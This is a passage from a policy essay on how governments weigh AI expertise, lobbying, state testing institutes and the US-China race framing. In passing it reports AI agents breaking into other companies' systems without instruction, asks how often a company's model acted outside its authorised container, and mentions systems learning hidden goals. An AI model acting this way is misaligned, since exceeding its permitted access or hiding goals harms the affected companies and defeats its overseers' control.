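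Such a trial would not be expensive. A group like ControlAI already has a list of legislators and can't see them all in the same month, so it could contact them in random order, ask everyone the same few questions beforehand, and compare those it had briefed with those still waiting. But if ControlAI is right about common knowledge, the briefed legislators will talk to the others, and the two groups will become more alike because the campaign is working. The group could avoid this by randomising whole legislatures, briefing some and leaving others until later. Britain has too few legislatures for that, but the United States has fifty at state level.

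## Whose expertise governments rely on

Most officials can't check what an expert tells them about AI, so they have to judge the expert instead. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in his 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* When two experts disagree, a novice doesn't know enough to say which is right. Goldman thought the novice could still get some evidence by watching how each expert handles the other's objections, checking their credentials and track records, seeing whether other experts agree, and asking what each has to gain. Courts use another cue, giving extra weight to statements that harm the person who makes them.

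### How much the cues can settle

Credentials help governments rule out some advisers, but they don't settle the main dispute about catastrophic AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has ridiculed the idea. The award is also better evidence of their expertise in how neural networks learn than in how governments or terrorists would use them.

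Agreement among experts is worth more when they reached their views separately. Bayes' rule shows why, if we write it in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose an official puts the probability of a danger at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and an expert is three times as likely to warn of a real danger as of an imaginary one. One warning raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A warning from a second, equally reliable expert who studied the matter separately raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%. But an expert who only repeats the first one's warning would do so whether or not the danger was real, so the probability stays at 25% however many such experts there are.

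In June 2026, after the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, 42 security executives and researchers signed a letter asking the department to lift them. iTnews reported in *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* that a third party's research paper had triggered the controls. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who signed the letter, wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. Anthropic had asked her to assess it before the controls began.

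Officials had one outside opinion, not 42, on whether the paper revealed anything dangerous, and it came from someone the company had chosen. The letter was much better evidence that rival models had similar abilities, because many of the other signatories used those models at work.

Governments have tried to build agreement among experts through the International AI Safety Report (2025), which draws on more than 100 experts and has an advisory panel with representatives from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is useful partly because it records where the experts disagree. But its secretariat is based in Britain's AI Security Institute, so an official who checks the institute's view against the report is not consulting a fully independent source.

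Track records are the hardest cue to use. Goldman's example was an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, which anyone can check by looking up on the day. No one will be able to check a prediction of extinction that way. Forecasts about AI's abilities can be checked, and some sceptics have done badly. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) doubted that developers could sustain the rising cost of training and described systems beyond those of 2023 as ones OpenAI "might never be able to build", but OpenAI has since built several. Enthusiasts have a poor record too. Since the middle of the last century, they have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades, as O'Sullivan points out in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. Even someone who foresaw how fast AI would improve may be wrong about whether people can control it.

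### Who gives the advice, and what they gain

AI companies know the most about their own systems and have the most money at stake. They want customers, government contracts and rules they can accept, and they can choose what to disclose. In a September letter to Dario Amodei, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had failed to release logs of its models' security incidents and had not fully answered most of the questions put to it. One of these was how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Congress can compel testimony, but a single representative cannot force a company to answer a letter fully.

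Although safety organisations don't sell AI, their influence and donations depend on people taking its dangers seriously, and often so does their staff's sense of purpose. Much of their money has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Another large donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who helped start the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz invested in it. An official might hear the same warning from a charity and a company without realising that they share backers.

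Academics have more freedom to say unwelcome things, but they too need grants, and some need computing power that only companies can afford. O'Sullivan argues that universities set up AI safety centres because they are desperate for industry funding and relevance. Researchers who study AI's effects on workers or minorities also have interests, since they gain attention and funding when governments turn to those subjects. These interests don't make any of them wrong, and an official who excludes everyone with an interest may have no experts left to consult.

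People also move between these groups. Matt Clifford advised two British prime ministers and was the main author of the country's AI action plan. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες* ("Revolving doors") reports his move to Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside the United States. It adds that Rishi Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and that George Osborne, a former chancellor, has joined OpenAI.

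Clifford at first planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. According to a minister's letter to Parliament (McDonald, 2026), officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards, including that Clifford would withdraw from decisions that could benefit the company. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the appointment became public. The next day the Business and Trade Committee asked the government what assessment it had made before approving the arrangement (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026). Nothing suggests that Clifford's earlier advice was slanted, but ministers and officials can see where a career in AI policy may lead, and an adviser who hopes for a job at a company has a reason not to annoy it.

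### What lobbying buys

The leading AI laboratories have only recently become large spenders in Washington. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and the chip-maker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so its figure isn't strictly comparable. These were records for all three companies, but Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

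Technology companies pay for lobbyists who can meet policymakers in person. Six of these companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, according to a count in Fortune (2026), or more than one for every two members of Congress. Not all of them work on AI, but it is getting hard to tell which ones do. "Every client has AI embedded now," one lobbyist told Bloomberg Government.

Election spending is far larger. In February, Sludge (2026), a news site that covers money in politics, reported that Leading the Future had $125 million, much of it from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Groups funded by Meta and Anthropic had $65 million and $20 million respectively. Leading the Future's affiliates had already campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-sponsored a state AI safety bill, although most of the group's advertisements didn't mention AI. Other legislators can conclude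 from this that safety bills are politically risky, even if they haven't heard any arguments about safety.

The effect of this lobbying is less clear. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists called the industry's campaign a success because no regulation had passed. But Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that nobody lobbies against. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, attributes the government's preference for soft signals over enforceable rules to the companies' lobbying. But an administration that already disliked regulation might have preferred soft signals anyway. In remarks carried by Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), Kak also concedes that the industry badly lost its fight to stop states from regulating AI.

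#### Two legislators in 2024

In 2024 a change of view in Congress coincided with a lobbying campaign. IBM and Meta led a loose effort, with support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch, to present AI as a business opportunity more than a threat to humanity. Ted Lieu, who helped lead a House task force on AI, had been "freaked out" by advanced AI the year before. He now told Politico that being scared was not enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat." Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, said colleagues now understood that AI's dangers did not include an army of evil robots. Obernolte, who had spent months talking to IBM and its allies, called licences for frontier models "the wrong path".

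Obernolte and Lieu were unusually poor targets for the campaign, even though the timing makes it look effective. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and Lieu a degree in computer science, so both could judge some of the arguments for themselves. Lieu's request was also reasonable in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in. By late 2026 he was pressing for shutdown requirements, so if the lobbyists did win him over, their influence didn't last. Obernolte was by then sponsoring a bill to put the federal AI testing centre into law, which a House committee had advanced in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He may not have changed position, since opposing licences is consistent with supporting testing.

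#### Asking the machine

Some officials now get advice from AI itself. Penta Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Six in ten use AI at least once a day. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to find it helpful in shaping their views (30% against 23%), and Democrats were more likely to avoid it entirely (13% against 5%).

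The survey question covered any topic, so it doesn't show that officials ask chatbots about extinction. If they do, they are consulting a product of the companies they may have to regulate. Even if a company doesn't rig the answers, its ordinary training choices affect how alarming or soothing a chatbot is about AI. That influence is harder for officials to identify than a lobbyist's, because they can ask a lobbyist who the client is.

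### Whether safety groups crowded out present harms

O'Sullivan accuses safety groups and their donors of steering governments towards imaginary disasters. On this account, effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, concluded that a small chance of extinction outweighs the suffering of people alive today. Its donors then paid for research, and its members took the idea into government jobs. O'Sullivan argues that superintelligence became a priority because a rich movement promoted it, while Amazon workers whose movements are dictated by an algorithm got much less attention.

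O'Shaughnessy gives examples of how this could help companies. The voluntary commitments that AI developers made to the White House in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they largely excluded products already on sale. Altman told senators that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy adds that when AI becomes a matter of national security, decisions move to forums where civil rights groups have no seat. Kak makes a similar point in a *Nature* editorial that the AI Now Institute reproduces, saying that open letters from industry leaders draw boundaries around "who counts as an expert". The editorial also argues that doom talk fuels competition between nations.

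Some evidence supports the charge that the underlying research is weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 entries, and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They found bold claims with little evidence, and several papers that tied loss of control to machines becoming conscious. One paper predicted that AI would develop motivations as it became aware of its own mortality.

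An official who had only those papers would be right to be unimpressed. But Bareis and colleagues searched in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and they left out the preprints and company reports where much of the technical work appears. The main argument about loss of control also requires only a system that competently pursues the wrong goal, not a conscious one. Their account of who influenced policy is even less convincing, because they credit Marc Andreessen and JD Vance with helping to bring the extinction agenda into American policymaking, though Andreessen's firm supported the 2024 campaign against it and Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris.

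Defenders of the safety groups can reply that nobody has shown that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to immediate harms. In experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This result may not apply to legislatures, because they have limited time, while members of the public can worry about both at once.

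The legislative record doesn't show much crowding out either. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes, but it has passed nothing comparable on loss of control of AI. The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates uses such as hiring and policing. If safety groups did capture these legislatures, their spending produced little law on catastrophic risk.

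Critics have a better case in Britain, where the government has put £360 million into an institute that concentrates on extreme risks. When ministers renamed it in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Even there, no one knows whether the money would otherwise have gone to present harms or to something unrelated to AI. The extreme risks have also become less speculative since O'Shaughnessy wrote, now that AI agents have broken into other companies' systems without being told to.

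### Whether companies profit from fear and reassurance

Critics also accuse companies of manipulation, but disagree about what form it takes. O'Sullivan thinks AI executives' warnings of catastrophe make them look indispensable, justify enormous investment and help them avoid questions about the harm they already do. Others think companies manipulate through reassurance instead, as in the 2024 campaign. Each accusation could be true of different companies, because their businesses differ. A laboratory with a lead may benefit from strict rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, while a firm that sells chips to everyone, or gives its models away, has more to lose from limits.

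It makes more sense to judge a company's statements about danger by what the speaker stands to lose than to dismiss every warning as marketing and every reassurance as lobbying. If we dismiss them all, none can count as evidence. By this test, Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 looks significant, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Musk endorsed the call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, arguing that laboratories already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace.

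Companies may give up less by slowing down than it seems. Amodei wanted competitors to slow down too, under a narrow exemption from competition law that would let them coordinate, and companies that slow down together keep their relative positions. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned that they could look like "moat digging". A company gives up more when it acts alone. At the end of the month, OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns. This is better evidence of worry than endorsing someone else's essay, although fear of lawsuits could explain part of the decision.

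When someone gives up a lot to make a claim, that shows only that they are sincere. Jacob Coxon gave up equity to warn about extinction, which is a good reason to think Coxon believes it, but people have given up more for beliefs that turned out to be false.

### What government testing adds

A government that can test AI systems itself has less need to guess at developers' motives. This helped when Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute judged Mythos substantially better at hacking than anything it had tested before. Ministers could then take the warning seriously without deciding whether they trusted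 Amodei.

The institute has about 100 staff, including former employees of intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Some staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay to work there. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, though keeping it would have been very lucrative. These choices are unusually good evidence that the institute is independent of AI companies, though not of their way of thinking, since many of its experts trained at those companies.

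The institute's researchers also receive no information about how companies train their top models, the Star reports. They can find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make anthrax by asking it thousands of times, but knowing what developers rewarded in training would greatly help them judge whether a system has learned a hidden goal. When the government institute changed its name, the AI Now Institute warned that superficial scrutiny could lead to AI systems being declared safe before they were ready. A pass from a government laboratory would reassure ministers more than one from a company, so a mistaken pass could do more damage.

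#### Access by permission

The institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, through what *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), calls "voluntary collaboration" with developers. That arrangement left Anthropic free to release Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* relayed a report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

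Britain got its access back in October, after ministers lobbied for it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited a summit hosted by King Charles with helping to bring ministers and technology executives together. That article and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* both report his remark that a country relying on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any such result will hold. A testing institute that can lose access this way has some reason to avoid embarrassing the companies or Washington, though there is no sign that Britain's institute has softened a finding.

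Parliament has also had trouble getting access to this expertise. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complains that a Commons committee asked to meet the institute in July and waited almost two months for a response, which proposed a date when members would be away.

#### The American centre

The American counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in the same country as the developers but has few other advantages. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. Even OpenAI has asked for it to have more money. The government hired and fired one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its research.

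Officials at the US government's AI testing centre have begun reporting informally to the White House, and the administration planned to move three senior officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that politics could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps funding. Both may be right, because testers close to the president are more likely to get a hearing but may also find it harder to deliver results the president would dislike. Outsiders can't check findings that the centre doesn't publish.

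The centre also relies on companies for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of the risks that AI models pose in chemistry. Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025, produced the test through a partnership with the centre. Some respondents to IST's survey complained about this sort of dependence on vendors, though the test itself may be excellent.

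Governments also need the power to act on what testing finds. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model that its institute thought might help people build weapons of mass destruction. The written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), mentions laws on public procurement and on chemical and biological incidents, but no power to block a release. The American government showed in June that it has such a power when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to Moussouris, it based that decision on a paper that hardly any outside experts had read.

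## What a race framing claims, and how it differs from real competition

Anyone who advises an American official on AI is likely to mention the race with China. The two countries do compete in AI. Both governments spend heavily on it, both armed forces want it, and companies in the two countries sell competing models. A race framing also implies that one country will win and the other will lose, an idea that combines several separate claims.

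### The claims inside the word

Someone who calls AI a race in the full sense is committed to five claims:

- The United States and China are the two runners, and both are trying to win.
- There is a finish line.
- The winner cannot share the prize.
- Speed decides who wins.
- Losing would be worse than any accident on the way.

People who talk of a race seldom say which of these they mean, and many would not accept all five.

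Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about AI race rhetoric since 2017, disputes even the claim that there are two competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes his argument that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly among American companies. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have also said they want to build AGI, so the disagreement is mainly about the Chinese government.

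The finish line is harder to identify. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, asked what countries were racing towards, since machine learning is a collection of methods with uses ranging from recognising objects to generating symphonies. International rankings offer a finish line of sorts. Holland Michel (2023), in *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, describes an index that gave having a national AI strategy the same weight as the rate of internet use, so a government could apparently improve its country's ranking by publishing a strategy. Poland made reaching the top ten of such an index an official aim.

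The clearest candidate for a finish line is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one country to dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how a state could gain such a lead very quickly if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could find countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and others think spies would soon erase any lead.

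David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, has a more modest idea of winning, in which "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, models and software. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this economic victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. A country that won in this sense would still have to compete to keep its customers.

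Governments often justify speed by pointing to a first-mover advantage. Holland Michel cites a review of eight Nordic strategy documents, nearly all of which used the idea. Companies that launch a product early often benefit, but a state has to put AI to good use as well as build it. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says the bottleneck is not necessarily the supply of models but slow adoption, especially in large, established organisations such as those in healthcare. A country could therefore reach a new level of AI first and still benefit less than one that reached it a year later.

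The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen stated the last claim most plainly when he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This claim matters most for catastrophic risk. A legislator who accepts only the other four can still want strict testing, because a serious accident could make a country lose the race. But if they think losing is worse than any accident, they have a reason to accept almost any risk of an accident to avoid losing.

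### What zero-sum means

A situation is zero-sum when one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. In this invented example, America and China can each either race or hold back, and the winner gains 1 point while the loser loses 1. The first number in each cell is America's result and the second is China's.

| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| US races | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| US holds back | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

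If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 0 on average. Because the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, no cell is better for both countries than another, and they have nothing to negotiate. An all-out race is also no worse for either country than mutual restraint.

Now suppose that when both countries race, they cut corners, which creates a 5% chance of a disaster in which each loses 10 points. That lowers each side's average by half a point, so the top left cell becomes −0.5, −0.5. Both countries would now be better off if both held back. They are still rivals, since either would gain by racing alone, and they may fail to agree. But the situation is no longer zero-sum, because both want to avoid the disaster.

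Ordinary economic competition is not zero-sum. If a Chinese company uses AI to discover a cancer drug, an American company may lose sales, but American patients can take the drug. Vance has compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025). Britain gained a great deal by industrialising first, but Germany and the United States also built engines and gained from them.

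A loose definition of the framing would include a lot of ordinary competition. *RheFrameDetect* (2021) describes software for finding "competition frames" in news about AI. One of its examples is a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in contests to process natural speech. These companies were competing, but Facebook can lose a contest like this without much harm to the United States.

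### Arms races and security dilemmas

In the strict sense, an arms race means states building up weapons in response to one another. It need not have a finish line, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept theirs up for about four decades without one. Being first doesn't always matter either. A Lowy Institute commentary points out that the Second World War would have gone differently if Germany or Japan had built the atomic bomb first, whereas coming second or third during the Cold War may have mattered much less. On this view, whether AI is a race depends on whether it will be a "super weapon" and whether the United States and China are in a struggle for survival.

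States in an arms race can also be wrong about who is ahead. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* describes how American policymakers in the late 1950s feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. Satellite photographs later showed that the "missile gap" was in America's favour. Similar mistakes may be easier to make with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it is harder to count than planes or missiles and tests of its abilities are often unreliable.

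Pascal and Hwang denied that AI was a strategic weapon and expected it to improve existing military equipment only gradually. Their view was reasonable in 2019 but is less convincing now that AI agents have broken into companies' systems without being told to. Still, most uses of AI have nothing to do with weapons, so "arms race", a term that fits missiles, describes only part of AI.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so both arm even if neither wants victory. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes something close to this in the computer chip trade. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each side could regard its own moves as defensive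 and the other's as a threat.

The distinction affects what a government should do. If China is determined to win, reassurance will only give it time. If China is mainly afraid of American dominance, every American acceleration will confirm that fear, and both sides would benefit from some way to check each other's behaviour. An official who assumes a race from the start may never ask which is true.

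### Hard cases

Under Biden, chip export controls were partly the race framing turned into policy. According to Transformer, many officials in that administration came to believe that AGI was near and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance, so they tried to deny China the chips it would need. The Trump administration is equally committed to winning, but it has allowed some sales to China. Around the time it published its Action Plan, it resumed exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which angered national security experts (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). It later authorised exports of the H200 as well (Modern Diplomacy, *The Power of the AI Chip*, 2026). David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

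The race framing can therefore justify both withholding chips and selling them, depending on what the speaker thinks winning means. People can also support the controls without thinking in terms of a race. They might not want to equip the Chinese army, or they might want more time to make AI safe. Asking supporters whether they would relax the controls in return for restraint that both sides could verify can help distinguish their motives, because someone who wants safety might agree but someone who wants to win would not.

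Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, testified to the House committee on China in June 2025 that America was in two races. The first was a familiar contest for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage, which he wanted America to "dominate" through deregulation and rapid deployment. The second was a race to superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". For that race, he suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a deal, if the two sides could verify it.

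Beall applies a race framing to commercial AI with hardly any reservations, treating two countries as the opponents, but he describes the contest over superintelligence as "humanity against time and our own creation". This distinction gave members of Congress who were worried about China a way to take loss of control seriously without sounding soft on Beijing. In practice, though, commercial AI and superintelligence depend on the same chips, data centres and researchers. A country that speeds up everything to dominate commercially will probably also reach superintelligence sooner, unless somebody sets a boundary between the two and enforces it.

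oiip, an Austrian research institute, also counts two races but divides them differently. It regards the contest between the United States and China as "genuinely first-past-the-post", while almost every other country can choose only whom to depend on.

Ro Khanna argues that neither country wins if people lose control of AI. This keeps the two competitors and the language of winning but adds an outcome in which both lose, so it is not a race framing as defined here. It may still sound like one to a colleague who isn't listening closely, which is probably part of its appeal in Washington.

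### How the phrase spread

American fears of losing at AI are older than the rivalry with China. In 1982 Japan's government began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers for AI, and the Pentagon soon started a large programme of its own. Japan's project never produced the machines its backers hoped for. Pascal and Hwang see the later alarm about China as partly a repeat of such episodes, in which Americans project worries about their own country onto a rival's technology.

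Before 2016, people who spoke of an AI "arms race" were often trying to prevent one. In July 2015, more than a thousand AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, warning that an arms race would be almost inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons.

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer dates the American race narrative to this plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

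Technology companies soon found other uses for the idea. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition could make America fall behind Chinese competitors. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, then gave the concern official standing. In 2021 it called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its 2019 interim report had also suggested talks with China and Russia about AI in nuclear command, though Pascal and Hwang complained that this proposal got too little attention.

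By 2024 some had made AGI itself the goal. That November another body created by Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The scientists on the original Manhattan Project feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but the project continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near one.

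The framing became the government's official position in 2025. On the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that alarmed many in Washington. Three weeks later in Paris, Vance told other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He said the AI future "will be won by building" power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He named no rival in that sentence, and he invited other countries to work with American firms.

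The Action Plan, published that July under the title "Winning the Race", opens by stating that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards, and it compares this with winning the space race. The space race had a clear finish line only because President Kennedy chose the Moon, after the Soviet Union had already put the first satellite and the first person into orbit.

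The plan calls for research on controlling AI and for tests of whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. One reason it gives is that adversaries will soon have models with similar risks to American ones. So officials can use a race framing and still support safety work, though they may then value it mainly as a way to learn about adversaries.

Both parties still use race language. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) describes a June 2026 Senate hearing at which members of both parties supported keeping America's lead. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for the country's future than beating China at AI. In September, Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

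### What its users gain

Defence companies can use the framing to win government funding. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022, and the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI was improving quickly in those years, so the request might have grown anyway. Transformer also cites a *New Yorker* account of Sam Altman telling intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

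Companies also use the framing to resist regulation. Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentions China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Action Plan and cites it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute has found the same argument in fights over competition law and privacy. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a legal scholar calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a government gives up oversight at home in the hope that dominance will bring security. The paper also finds that officials and firms in both China and America use the arms race frame this way.

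Politicians and campaigners gain attention and allies from a race framing. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that one can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. Werner thinks competition with China is almost the only argument that still wins money from both parties. Schiff and Schiff found that state legislators were just as interested in ethics, which is a reason for some doubt, though state legislators don't run foreign policy.

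Both opponents of regulation and people concerned about catastrophic risk use the race framing. Some of the officials who designed Biden's chip controls had previously worked on catastrophic risk. Amodei, who later asked for a slowdown, argued in 2024 that democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Many of these people clearly believe what they say, but people can also profit from beliefs they sincerely hold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 on the need to beat China, then started an investment fund based on its ideas. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

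### The critics, and the reply that the rivalry is real

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) gave an early and influential warning about the rhetoric, four months after China's plan appeared. They considered the dangers of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. They accepted that there was competition and that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy" by companies and states, but they worried that people could bring about a worse competition by talking as though it already existed. They also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage countries to work together.

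McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, makes a different criticism, arguing that the rhetoric draws on an old American habit of treating Asian people as a threat. In 1982, when many Americans blamed Japanese carmakers for lost jobs, two white men in Detroit beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. McInerney sees a continuity between the fears of that period and the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022. People can speak of a race without thinking this way, and they can say "the Chinese government" when they mean it. But when the rival is called simply "China", it is easy to suspect a Chinese-born researcher in California of working for it.

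Much of the criticism comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote both the 2018 paper and the study behind the Transformer article, and in 2025 he called the race a fiction, so these are not three independent sources of criticism.

Defenders of race language reply that the rivalry is real and that saying so is honest. Outside observers generally told The Hill in 2025 that the administration was not overstating how intense the race was or how important it was to win. One of them worked for the investment firm Wedbush Securities, but people without money at stake agree with much of this. Pascal and Hwang called American leadership in AI "imperative", and Werner believes AI is too powerful to let rivals have the advantage. China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. A legislator who heard only that the race was a fiction would struggle to understand why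 the two countries are restricting each other's supplies of chips and metals.

This is a good reply to anyone who denies the rivalry, but a weaker defence of the word "race". Evidence that China wants to lead in AI supports the claim that there are two competitors, but it does not show that there is a finish line, that the winner can keep the prize, or that an AI catastrophe would be better than second place. Honest advisers could describe the competition in full detail and leave those claims out until they had evidence for them.

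Critics also have to allow that the race framing may have become more accurate. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on a collection of Cambridge essays whose contributors think the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. If they are right, nearly ten years of talking about a race may have helped to start one. Even a government that never believed in the race would then have to decide how to respond to a rival that does.

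## The argument that slowing down lets China win

A country that slows down while its rival keeps going will eventually fall behind. In Washington, people often treat this as reason enough to reject limits on AI. After campaigners called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a one-sided pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). To get from there to the conclusion that America should race, one needs five premises:

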